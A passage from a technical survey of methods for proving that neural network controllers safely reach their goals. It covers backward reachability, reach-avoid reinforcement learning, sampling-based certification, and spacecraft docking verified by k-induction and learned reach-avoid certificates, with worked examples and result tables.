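On the attitude system, doubling the number of neurons barely changed CRISP's computation time. The attitude networks have fewer neurons than the TORA networks, yet their inner sets took several hundred times as long to compute. The number of state variables and the complexity of the dynamics seem to affect computation time more than the size of the network does.

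The baseline for the complete proofs is forward analysis over all T steps, which proves arrival and safety in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each property. Times are in seconds.

| System and controller | Forward only, both proofs | FABRIC, arrival | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
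| TORA, large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |
| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

FABRIC was faster overall only on the unicycle, by a factor of two to four. It replaced just three of the 50 forward steps there, yet each proof took less than a quarter of the forward run's time, so the last few forward steps must have been very slow. On the attitude system, the safety proof alone was faster than forward analysis, but the arrival proof was slower because of the search for inner sets. Both of FABRIC's proofs need the same forward sets, so computing them only once would probably reduce the total times.

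The published description of the unicycle limits the operating domain to speeds between −1 and 1, but the car starts at a speed of about 1.5. At least one of these numbers is probably a misprint. The domain matters for the safety proof because DRiPy searches for dangerous states only inside it. If the car could leave the domain, the outer set might miss a state that leads to a collision.

### Networks that are easier to bound

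A designer who has not yet trained the network can choose one that is easier to analyse. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, use networks whose neurons apply polynomials instead of ReLUs. (Shoukry also co-wrote the 2021 method for the wheeled robot.) Each polynomial has the Bernstein form

q(z) = c₀B₀(z) + c₁B₁(z) + … + cₙBₙ(z),

where training chooses the coefficients c. On the neuron's input interval, the functions B₀ to Bₙ are never negative and always add up to 1. The value of q is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

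These bounds tighten as the interval shrinks. On [−1, 1], the polynomial z² has coefficients 1, −1 and 1, which bound it between −1 and 1, although it is never negative. On [0, 1], its coefficients are 0, 0 and 1, which give the exact range.

BernBRS computes inner and outer sets together. It divides the inputs into regions, each defined by a box of inputs and an interval for every neuron. For each region, it finds linear functions of the input that bound the network's output from below and above, and then does one of three things:

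- If the bounds show that every input in the region leads to the target, it adds the region to both the inner and the outer set.
- If they show that no input does, it discards the region.
- Otherwise, it splits the region and examines the parts.

Before splitting a region, BernBRS works backward from the target through the layers to remove inputs that cannot reach the target. It can invert a neuron over any interval where its polynomial only rises or only falls.

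A large network has too many neurons to split them all, so BernBRS has to choose where to split. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is a sum with one term per neuron, so the algorithm can identify the neurons that contribute most. Halving a neuron's interval removes about three quarters of its term. BernBRS compares this reduction with the gain from splitting the input box instead, and picks the better option. If it runs out of time, it puts the undecided regions in the outer set, so the result is still valid.

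Albool and Shoukry measure accuracy with two ratios. The inner ratio is the volume of the inner set divided by that of the true set, and the outer ratio is the volume of the true set divided by that of the outer set. Both equal 1 when the answer is exact. They first ran the method 859 times on random networks with two inputs. No sampled point contradicted either set, and on some of the networks both ratios were at least 0.97.

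They then tested image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. The targets covered about half of each input box, so an outer ratio of 0.5 means the outer set excludes almost nothing. The table shows average results for four-layer networks trained in two ways.

| Images | Neurons per layer | First training method: inner, outer | Second training method: inner, outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.63, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.83 |
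| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 500 | 0.48, 0.63 | 0.14, 0.55 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100 | 0.43, 0.67 | 0.16, 0.58 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 500 | 0.37, 0.64 | 0.06, 0.54 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.57 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.02, 0.51 |

The first training method limits how steep each neuron's polynomial can be, which probably helps keep the bounds tight. With the second method, the inner sets of the largest networks nearly disappeared. The baseline, adapted from Rober and colleagues' method, still did worse. With a similar amount of time, it found no inner set in any of the 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105 of them.

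Only one of the experiments involves a controller. In it, a Bernstein network with 128 hidden neurons controls Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions, simulated in MuJoCo. The robot fell eight times in 50 test runs. For five of these falls, Albool and Shoukry computed which states lead to the fall within 20 steps, or one second.

To do this, they replaced the simulator with a linear model around the path the robot had taken. They then merged the model and the controller into a single network with up to 40 layers. The 200 calculations took 12.4 hours of GPU time in total, and no sampled state contradicted the results.

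The certificate covers only the linear model, and Albool and Shoukry say their results are not formal guarantees for the simulator or a physical robot. The model doesn't account for changes in which parts of the robot touch the ground, and its errors can grow over time. In some tests, its state variables reached about a million, which is impossible for a real robot.

The target in this experiment is a fall, so the experiment tests safety rather than whether the controller reaches a goal. In the linear model, the system is certain not to fall if it starts outside the outer set, and certain to fall if it starts in the inner set. To prove that a controller reaches a goal, a designer could use that goal as the target instead.

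### Checking a modular controller one cell at a time

Sun and Shoukry's controller gets the wheeled robot to its goal on time if every cell's network moves the robot to a cell closer to the goal in one step. None of the papers on backward analysis tests such a controller, but their tools could probably check this condition.

Forward analysis is enough for a single step. FABRIC already tests whether all the possible next states of a box lie inside a target. Here, the box would be the cell and the target would be the cells that count as progress. If these cells form a union of several boxes, the program that BURNS uses to compare starting states with such a union could handle it. Each cell's network has only four hidden neurons, and the bounds on the sine and cosine should be tight because the cell covers a narrow range of headings.

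Backward analysis is useful when the robot needs several steps to leave a cell, so the one-step condition fails. The designer could first find the states in the cell from which the robot is guaranteed to make progress in one step, then the states from which its next step is guaranteed to either make progress or enter the first group, and so on. If these groups cover the whole cell, the robot eventually makes progress from every state in it.

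In the earlier line example with b = −0.6, the states in [2, 2.6) reach the next cell in one step. Those in [2.6, 3) first move into [2, 2.6), so they reach it in two steps. The next cell can be split the same way, so this analysis proves arrival even though the one-step condition fails.

The calculation uses only one cell's network if the robot stays in that cell until it makes progress. But the wheeled robot may first turn into a neighbouring heading interval, where a different network takes over. The designer would then have to analyse all the networks for the same area of floor together, and the program would need extra yes-or-no variables to record which network is active. With eight heading intervals, these networks have 32 hidden neurons in total, a third as many as the smallest network in the FABRIC benchmarks.

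The inner sets would also have to cover each cell completely. A single box from SHARP or CRISP would usually leave gaps, so the designer would need a union of boxes or smaller cells. If part of a cell remains uncovered, the designer at least knows where to collect more training data.

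## Learning which states can reach the goal: reach-avoid reinforcement learning

Finding the states that can reach a goal gets harder with each added state variable, and most of the methods described so far also need the system's equations. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator to train the controller in. However, it normally maximises a sum of rewards, which is a poor way to express a reach-avoid specification. Suppose a robot gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step inside an obstacle. It then scores higher by cutting through a thin obstacle to the goal (about 0.9 points) than by staying safe without arriving (0 points).

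Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues replace the sum of rewards with a value whose sign shows whether the system can safely reach the goal from a given state (*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

### Two margins and one value

They describe the task with two functions of the state s. The target margin l(s) is the distance to the goal, counted as negative inside it. The safety margin g(s) is positive inside the failure set (the obstacles) and negative outside, where its size is the distance to the nearest obstacle. A path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on then has the outcome

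the minimum over all times t of max{l(sₜ), g(s₀), g(s₁), …, g(sₜ)}.

For a given t, the maximum is zero or less only if the system is in the goal at time t and has hit no obstacle up to then. The value V(s) is the lowest outcome any controller can achieve from s, so V(s) ≤ 0 exactly when some controller can bring the system safely from s to the goal. If distances are in metres, a value of −0.5 means the system can get half a metre inside the goal while staying at least half a metre from every obstacle.

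This reach-avoid specification requires safety only until the robot reaches its goal. A robot that reaches the goal and then hits the wall behind it because it cannot stop has still met the specification. Sun and Shoukry's analysis would discard that robot's starting state, because they require the robot to avoid obstacles forever.

A designer can't solve for reaching the goal and staying safe separately and then combine the answers, because from some states one route reaches the goal and another keeps the robot safe, but no route does both.

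### One backup is one predecessor step

The value function satisfies the equation

V(s) = max{g(s), min{l(s), minᵤ V(s′)}},

where s′ is the state that follows s under the input u. Computing the right-hand side from a current estimate of V gives a new estimate, and this calculation is a Bellman backup.

The iteration starts from V₀ = max{l, g}, which is zero or less only in the goal. After the next backup, a state has a value of zero or less if it is safe and either is in the goal or has an input leading to a state whose previous value was zero or less. This is the set-based iteration from W₀ to W₁, W₂ and so on, with a number at each state instead of a yes or no.

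To illustrate the calculation, take a robot on a row of five positions, with the goal at position 0 and the obstacle at position 3. At each step, the robot can move one position left or right, or stay where it is. The margins are l(s) = s − 0.5 and g(s) = 0.5 − |s − 3|.

| Position | 0 (goal) | 1 | 2 | 3 (obstacle) | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| g | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
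| V₀ | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| V₁ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| V₂ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| V₃ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Position 1 joins the winning set after one backup and position 2 after two. At the third backup, position 3 has a neighbour in the winning set, but its own safety margin keeps its value at 0.5. The values don't change after that, and position 4 never joins the winning set because it can reach the goal only through the obstacle.

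### Why learning needs a discount

The equation has other solutions too. If V(4) is any number between −0.5 and 0.5, and the other values are those of V₃, a backup changes nothing. This happens because the robot can stay at position 4, so the backup can compute V(4) from V(4) itself. A solution with V(4) = −0.5 would wrongly count position 4 as winning. The iteration from V₀ avoids this error because its values start high and fall only when a real route lowers them. A neural network starts from arbitrary values, so it could converge to a false solution.

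Convergence proofs for reinforcement learning usually require the backup to be a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest gap between any two value functions by at least a fixed factor. The solutions with V(4) = −0.5 and V(4) = 0.5 are 1 apart both before and after a backup, so the backup isn't a contraction.

Hsu and colleagues repair it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The new backup is

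γ max{g(s), min{l(s), minᵤ V(s′)}} + (1 − γ) max{l(s), g(s)}.

The discounted equation treats the run as if it had a probability of 1 − γ of ending immediately, in which case only the current margins count. Taking a maximum or minimum with a fixed number never widens the gap between two candidate solutions, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so the equation has exactly one solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, connects this property with temporal-difference learning, in which each simulated step corrects the current estimate.

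For the row, the discounted solutions are:

| γ | 0 (goal) | 1 | 2 | 3 (obstacle) | 4 | Winning positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 1.88 | 2.85 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.20 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 1.82 | 0, 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.21 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0, 1, 2 |

Stopping now is never better than following the best available plan, so mixing in the value of stopping can raise V(s) but never lower it. The discounted winning set is therefore conservative, meaning that it includes no losing states. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set never shrinks as γ increases and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

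The discount factor γ must be very close to 1 when the goal is far away. In a longer row with the same target margin and no obstacle, a position 10 steps from the goal counts as winning only if γ is above about 0.99, and a position 100 steps away only if γ is above about 0.9999. But Hsu and colleagues found that training became extremely slow if it started with γ as high as 0.99, so in some experiments they started at 0.8 and gradually raised γ to 0.999999.

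Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, place the discount elsewhere. They multiply the margins at step t by γᵗ, which changes their size but not their sign. With the signs used here, their backup is

max{g(s), min{l(s), γ minᵤ V(s′)}},

with an additional worst case over any disturbance. This backup is also a contraction, and its winning set is exact for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, prove a similar result in continuous time for reaching a goal without obstacles.

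The exact set can still be hard to learn. In the row, position 2 has the value −0.5γ², while position 4, which can stay safe forever but never reach the goal, has the value 0. If γ is 0.95 and the goal is 100 steps away, a winning state has a value of about −0.003, which a small network error could make indistinguishable from 0. Li and colleagues found that small discount factors made the learned sets too small.

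### What a deep network loses

Hsu and colleagues learn the discounted values with Q-learning. In its simplest form, a table stores a number Q(s, u) for every state and input, which is the value of applying u first and acting optimally afterwards. After each simulated step from s to s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, u) part of the way toward

γ max{g(s), min{l(s), min over u′ of Q(s′, u′)}} + (1 − γ) max{l(s), g(s)}.

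(The published rule has a maximum over u′, presumably a misprint, since the controller wants the lowest value.)

They prove that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1, given finitely many states and inputs, endless exploration of all of them, and corrections that shrink at a suitable rate. However, the proof covers a grid on which each cell and input lead to a single next cell. In the real system, states in the same cell may move to different cells under the same input, which is the problem that made the edges in Sun and Shoukry's graphs unreliable.

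A deep network replaces the table when there are too many states to list. Training the network has no comparable proof of convergence, and the resulting winning set may no longer be conservative, since a small error can turn a positive value into a negative one.

Hsu and colleagues measured such errors by comparing each network's predictions with simulated runs of its own controller. A false success is a state from which the network predicts its controller will reach the goal safely, but the controller fails. A false failure is the reverse.

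| Task | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, sharp turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Attacker against defender | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

Each Dubins car had to enter an inner circle without leaving an outer one. The lander had to reach a target region without touching the ground or the edges of the screen. In the last task, an attacking car tried to reach a target before a defending car caught it, so the backup took a minimum over the attacker's inputs and a maximum over the defender's.

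They also compared reach-avoid learning with the usual sum of rewards, using a point that moves steadily upward and can only steer sideways. They trained each version 50 times. With a collision penalty of 0.1, the usual method learned much more slowly. With a penalty of 1, it learned a reasonable winning set, but its paths often passed close to obstacles and its final success rate was lower. In a second layout with two thin obstacles, the usual method failed from much of the area below them, even when training runs ended at every collision. The reach-avoid controller succeeded from nearly all of the winning set, except for some states near its upper edge.

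### Checking ahead with an untrusted controller

Hsu and colleagues treat the trained network as an "untrusted oracle", using its controller but not its predictions. To test a state, they run the controller from there in a simulator and see whether it reaches the goal safely. If the simulator is accurate, this test can't produce a false success. For the two Dubins cars, it cut the false-success rate to zero, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%.

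The same test can supervise another controller, such as one trained to save energy:

1. Start in a state from which the learned controller passes the test.
2. Let the other controller propose an input.
3. Simulate that input, followed by the learned controller.
4. If the simulated run reaches the goal safely, apply the proposed input. Otherwise, apply the learned controller's input.

Either way, the next state also has a successful run, so the system always has a known safe route to the goal.

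However, the system may never finish that route. Suppose the robot in the row is at position 1 and the other controller always proposes staying there. Every simulation succeeds, because the learned controller could still reach the goal in one step, so the supervisor approves every proposal and the robot never moves. Requiring the simulated run to reach the goal by a fixed deadline would prevent this, because the supervisor would eventually reject any further delay.

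A single run is also not enough if an opponent or a disturbance can behave differently. Hsu and colleagues took states from which the attacking car won its simulated run and tried up to 59,049 sequences of defender moves in each round of checks. In 33% of these states, at least one sequence stopped the attacker.

### Certifying a whole set of starting states

Li and colleagues extend the check to small balls of starting states and bounded disturbances. They simulate the learned controller from the centre of a ball without disturbances and record its inputs. If the same inputs act on another state in the ball, the distance between the two paths after t steps is at most

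Lᵗε + (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)Dδ.

ε is the radius of the ball, δ is the largest disturbance, and L and D are Lipschitz constants for the state and the disturbance. If the margins along the central path are large enough to cover this distance, every state in the ball reaches the goal safely under every permitted disturbance. This formal guarantee holds even if the network was trained badly, provided the constants and disturbance limits are correct.

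The bound can grow quickly with the number of steps. For their drone-racing task, they chose a discount factor of 0.95, which implies that L is at most about 1.05. An initial error of 0.1 can therefore grow to about 0.22 over the 15 steps they check, before counting disturbances. They also developed a tighter but slower check based on second-order cone programs, a type of convex optimisation problem. Both checks can run about ten times a second while the drone flies.

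In the race, one drone has to overtake another and pass through a gate. The system has 12 state variables, and the other drone's acceleration is partly unpredictable. In simulations with random disturbances, the controller succeeded from 88.9% of states in the learned winning set and from all of the sampled states in the certified set. For a car overtaking on a highway, a task with 10 state variables, the figures were 99.2% and 100%.

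Li and colleagues tested 50 certified starting states with real drones. The drone overtook its opponent from all of them, not counting crashes caused by low batteries or motion-tracking failures.

### Certificates for a probability of arrival

Random disturbances may make it impossible to guarantee that a controller reaches the goal, so some methods learn the probability of reaching it safely. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) proves that this probability can be written exactly as an expected sum of rewards, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can be used to learn it. In a simple case, the controller gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise, and the run ends when it reaches the goal or hits an obstacle. The expected total reward is then the probability of reaching the goal safely.

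Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, also want to limit a running cost, such as battery use. Their controller should minimise the cost while keeping the probability of safe arrival above a threshold p. They give the two margins fixed values at the sets that matter. In the goal, l is −M, and elsewhere it is positive. In the failure set, g is M, and elsewhere it is −M. For a given controller, they solve

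V(s) = max{g(s), min{l(s), γ E[V(s′)]}},

where E is the average over the random next state. They prove that if V(s) is negative, the probability of safe arrival from s is at least −V(s)/M. They call such a lower bound a reach-avoid probability certificate.

The bound is valid because a run that arrives safely after T steps can contribute at most γᵀ to −V(s)/M, which is never more than 1. But the bound is weak when the goal is far away. Suppose a robot arrives safely with probability 0.9, always after 100 steps, and γ is 0.99. Since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, the highest probability the certificate can guarantee is about 0.33.

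Pan and colleagues therefore divide the certificate by a compensation factor, the average of γᵀ over successful runs. In this example, dividing by 0.37 could restore the correct answer of 0.9. But a second network has to estimate the factor from successful runs, and an estimate of 0.3 would give an impossible probability of 1.1. Pan and colleagues say the corrected number "is not a certified probability bound", although training uses it to decide whether a state meets the threshold.

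The formal guarantee therefore applies to the exact solution V, but training uses learned estimates and the uncertified correction. For systems with finitely many states and inputs, the convergence theorem guarantees only that the controller is locally optimal for this substitute problem, not that it reaches the goal with probability p.

The evidence on the trained controllers comes from experiments. Pan and colleagues set p to 0.5 and compared their backup with an earlier one that gives a learning signal only at the goal. Both used the compensation factor and the same amount of training. The two simulated walking robots had 10% random noise in their actions.

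| Task | Goal-only signal | New backup |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| Point robot | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47.1% | 87.6% |

The percentages are the shares of runs that reached the goal. When Pan and colleagues set the threshold p to 0 for the hopper, it learned to save energy by barely moving and rarely reached the goal. Thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates with moderate energy use. Higher thresholds sharply increased energy use but improved the success rate only slightly.

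### Learning backward from the deadline

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time theory behind these value functions, which it finds by solving a differential equation. Hsu and colleagues say grid-based solvers are practical only up to about five state variables. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) instead train neural networks backward in time from a deadline.

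For each time step k up to the deadline K, they define a backward reach-avoid tube. This is the set of states from which the controller can safely reach the goal by the deadline, whatever the disturbances. With the margins used here, its value function satisfies

V(s, K) = max{l(s), g(s)}

V(s, k) = max{g(s), min{l(s), minᵤ max_w V(s′, k + 1)}}.

The recursion needs no discount because each value depends only on values closer to the deadline, and the values at the deadline are known. A state's value therefore no longer depends on itself when the system stays still. Network errors can still build up over many steps, so Feng and colleagues divide the time into windows with separate networks. They train the network for the last window first, correct it with simulated runs, freeze it, and use it as the starting point for the preceding window.

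They choose inputs by setting one component at a time to its upper or lower limit, simulating the next state and keeping the limit that gives the better value. A second network learns to imitate these choices. Testing only the limits avoids computing how steeply V changes in each direction, which is difficult near sharp edges, but it excludes moderate inputs. For example, if x′ = x + u, the goal is [−0.2, 0.2] and u can be only −1 or 1, a state at 0.5 jumps back and forth between 0.5 and −0.5 forever, although an input of −0.5 would reach the goal in one step. Feng and colleagues prove that, without an opponent, the restriction can only make the computed set too small, and that the error disappears as the time step shrinks.

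The main reach-avoid test has ten state variables. Two cars travelling in opposite directions on a narrow road must pass a stranded vehicle and reach their goals within 8 seconds. One controller drives both cars and has to make one of them give way early. In runs from 100,000 starting states typical of traffic, it succeeded 99.71% of the time. The success rate fell to 9.3% with a single network for all time steps, and to 65.6% without the corrections from simulated runs.

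Feng and colleagues also tested Hsu and colleagues' 2021 method on this task. Its network predicted success from 99.97% of the starting states, but its controller succeeded from only 3.5%. The deep network did not preserve the conservative predictions that the discounted backup gives in theory.

For their own networks, they give a probabilistic guarantee, based on Lin and Bansal's sampling method, that at most 1% of the typical starting states lead to failure, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. About 2,300 random test runs would have been enough for this guarantee if none had failed. Over the whole state space, they could verify only 3.8% of states, but most of the others cannot succeed under any controller, since the cars face the wrong way or are about to crash.

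They also tested the method on a system with 80 state variables and a known answer, where the task was to reach a goal with no obstacles to avoid. The network wrongly accepted 2.1% of the losing states and wrongly rejected 0.005% of the winning ones. Another test, on a small physical racing car, covered only safety. The method acted as a safety filter and prevented collisions for ten laps, while the unfiltered controller crashed three times in its first lap.

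In a pursuit game with ten state variables, two learned pursuers had to catch an evader without hitting obstacles or each other. They caught it in 88% of trials when it used a standard sampling-based planner, but in only 42% when it used a learned policy. These measured rates apply only to the opponents tested, whereas the exact reach-avoid tube would cover every opponent within the permitted limits.

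## A spacecraft docking controller: proving arrival by induction and by certificates

A learned value function can predict success where its own controller fails, but a verifier can check whether a trained network meets the conditions required for a proof of arrival. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) looked for such a proof for a spacecraft that must dock with another. They tried induction, certificates and several kinds of reachability analysis, and report which attempts failed and which worked. A companion paper by largely the same team, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), describes the certificate method in full.

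### The docking task

A "deputy" spacecraft moves in a plane toward a "chief" at the origin. Its state consists of its position (x, y) and velocity (ẋ, ẏ), and the controller sets a thrust of up to 1 newton along each axis. The accelerations are

ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fₓ/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m

where m is 12 kg and n, which comes from the chief's orbit, is 0.001027 radians per second. Close to the chief, the orbital terms hardly matter. At a distance of 10 metres and a speed of 0.2 metres per second, they add less than 0.0005 m/s², while full thrust along one axis gives 0.083 m/s².

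The safety condition limits the deputy's speed to 0.2 + 2n × (distance to the chief) m/s. The limit is about 0.22 m/s at 10 metres and falls to 0.2 m/s at the chief. A deputy that starts from rest near the chief and fires at full thrust along one axis exceeds the limit in about 2.5 seconds.

The original goal is a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres around the chief. Mandal and colleagues replace it with a square 0.7 metres wide, which fits inside the circle and has straight sides that a verifier can handle. They also replace the speed limit with a piecewise-linear one that is very slightly stricter. Both changes are sound because the first shrinks the goal and the second enlarges the unsafe set.

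Before trying to prove anything, they trained networks of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 runs of each. The deputy started at rest, up to 10 metres from the chief along each axis.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Safe | Docked | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
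| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

The smallest network never broke the speed limit but rarely docked. Three of the others almost always docked but usually broke the limit on the way.

### Ruling out long runs without progress

Induction over k steps, or k-induction, can prove that something good eventually happens. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes the method for learned controllers. The verifier searches for k consecutive states, starting from any state, reachable or not, none of which is good. If no such sequence exists, every run visits a good state within any k consecutive states. If the verifier finds such a sequence, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the state where the sequence starts. The designer then tries a larger k.

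Amir and colleagues applied this to a network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They proved that the network eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent and eventually lowers it if they stay poor. The first proof used k = 2 and took a few seconds. The second used k = 5 and took about four and a half hours, partly because the verifier has to analyse k copies of the network at once.

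For docking, the obvious good state is "docked", but k would then have to be at least as long as the longest trip. The average trip takes 50 steps or more, which is far too many copies. Mandal and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of progress that appears sooner. They measured distance as |x| + |y| and speed as |ẋ| + |ẏ|, both of which are piecewise linear, and tried to prove that

after k steps, either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than ε.

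If this holds at every state, the deputy must eventually move closer to the chief. Otherwise its speed would repeatedly fall by more than ε until it became negative, which is impossible.

### Design for verification

The proof failed for the original controller, which had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k it tried. In one counterexample, the deputy started almost at rest about 0.7 metres from the chief, moved steadily away, and turned back only after many steps.

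Mandal and colleagues then changed the training so that the resulting controller would be easier to verify, an approach they call design for verification:

- They cut each hidden layer to 20 neurons and replaced the smooth tanh functions with ReLUs.
- They started training runs within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150, and required the deputy to come within 0.25 metres instead of 0.5.
- They stopped giving the network its current speed and the speed limit as separate inputs, since these had encouraged irregular paths.
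- They rewarded the deputy for reducing |x| + |y|, the same distance that appears in the proof.

The new distance reward is φ(d) − φ(d′), where d is the distance after the step, d′ is the distance before it, and

φ(d) = 2 × 2^(−d/5) + 2 × 2^(−d/0.5).

The second term makes the reward for progress much larger near the chief. Moving from 1 metre to 0.5 earns about eight times as much as moving from 5 metres to 4.5. Over a whole run, the rewards sum to the difference between φ at the end and φ at the start, so the deputy gains nothing by moving away and coming back. With the retrained controller, the deputy flew almost straight to the chief from the starting point of the earlier counterexample.

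The proof then succeeded for positions up to 25 metres from the chief along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis. Marabou, a neural network verifier, checked 71 regions using values of k from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half the regions took less than two seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the chief were the hardest to verify.

### What the induction does not prove

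Mandal and colleagues call this result a verification of liveness, but they acknowledge that it does not prove that the deputy reaches the chief. Suppose the deputy alternates forever between two states, one at a distance of 2 metres with a speed of 0.1 and the other at 1 metre with a speed of 0.2. Its distance falls on the way in and its speed falls on the way out, so both moves satisfy the condition even though the deputy never docks.

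They suggest proving a second condition in future work: whenever the deputy's first step takes it closer, it must be closer by more than ε at some later step. As written, this would not be enough either, because the swinging deputy satisfies it. Its inward move brings it 1 metre closer, and the condition does not apply when its first step is outward.

The proof also covers only states within the stated limits. To apply it to a whole run, a designer would have to show that the deputy never exceeds those limits, for example by moving faster than 0.2 metres per second along one axis.

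The oscillating deputy satisfies the condition because the condition allows its distance to fall while its speed rises, and then the reverse. Requiring a single quantity to decrease at every step would rule this out.

### A function that must keep falling

A reach-avoid certificate is a function V of the state that provides such a quantity. It combines the roles of the Lyapunov and barrier functions that Reis and colleagues' controller used separately. For constants α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy four conditions:

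- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- If x is outside the goal and V(x) ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.
- V never falls below some number ψ.

These conditions are enough because, on any run from a starting state, V is at most β at first and falls by at least ε at each step until the run reaches the goal. V therefore never rises to α, so the run never enters an unsafe state. After t steps outside the goal, V is at most β − tε. V cannot be less than ψ there, so the run reaches the goal within (β − ψ)/ε steps.

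The function V(x) = x is a certificate for the earlier line example, where x′ = x − 0.6 and the goal is [0, 1). For starting states up to 2.9 and an obstacle that begins at 3, the constants can be β = 2.9, α = 3, ψ = 0 and ε = 0.6. The bound is 2.9/0.6, or about 4.8, so the state arrives within four steps. Sun and Shoukry's Theorem 10 could not prove this, because Dist stays the same while the state remains in a cell, whereas V can decrease.

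V can be any function that passes the checks, and each check involves only one step. Unlike the reach-avoid value function, it does not have to describe the best that any controller could do.

### Training the certificate and the controller together

Mandal and colleagues represent V with a second network, which has two hidden layers of 30 neurons. They start from a controller trained by reinforcement learning and then repeat three steps:

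1. Train V and the controller together on sampled states. The loss penalises starting states where V is above β and states where V does not fall by enough.
2. When the loss reaches zero, use Marabou to search for any state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, add nearby states to the training data and return to step 1.

The loop ends when Marabou proves that no violations remain, or after 12 hours. Marabou checks every state in the region, whereas sampling alone would leave some states unchecked, as in Xu and colleagues' car controllers.

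The third condition applies only where V is at most β, so training can go wrong if the network removes the penalty by raising V above β instead of meeting the condition. The first condition prevents this at the starting states, but only if the training data contain enough of them.

The team also simplified the problem with what they call filtering: they fixed V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe set, so the network supplies V only for all other states. The unsafe states then satisfy their condition automatically. Without filtering, a random network at the start of training may give high values to some goal states, so that a step into the goal looks like a failure.

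They tested the method on square starting areas centred on the chief, with the deputy at rest. The unsafe set included every position more than 1 metre beyond the starting area along either axis, and every state that broke the speed limit. The table shows how many of five attempts produced a verified controller and certificate.

| Starting area, each axis | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
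| −1 to 1 m | 1 | 5 |
| −2 to 2 m | 0 | 5 |
| −3 to 3 m | 0 | 2 |
| −4 to 4 m | 0 | 0 |
| −5 to 5 m | 0 | 0 |

Successful attempts with filtering took between 25 minutes and 2.7 hours.

The bound on the number of steps is far too loose to serve as a deadline. In these experiments β is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁷. If the lowest value of V is −10, the proof allows 110 million steps for a trip that takes about 50 in simulation. Training aims for a larger fall of 10⁻⁴ per step, and if the verifier could confirm that, the bound would drop to 110,000. A designer who needs a deadline would have to train V to fall even faster than that, relative to its range.

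### Covering a larger area in stages

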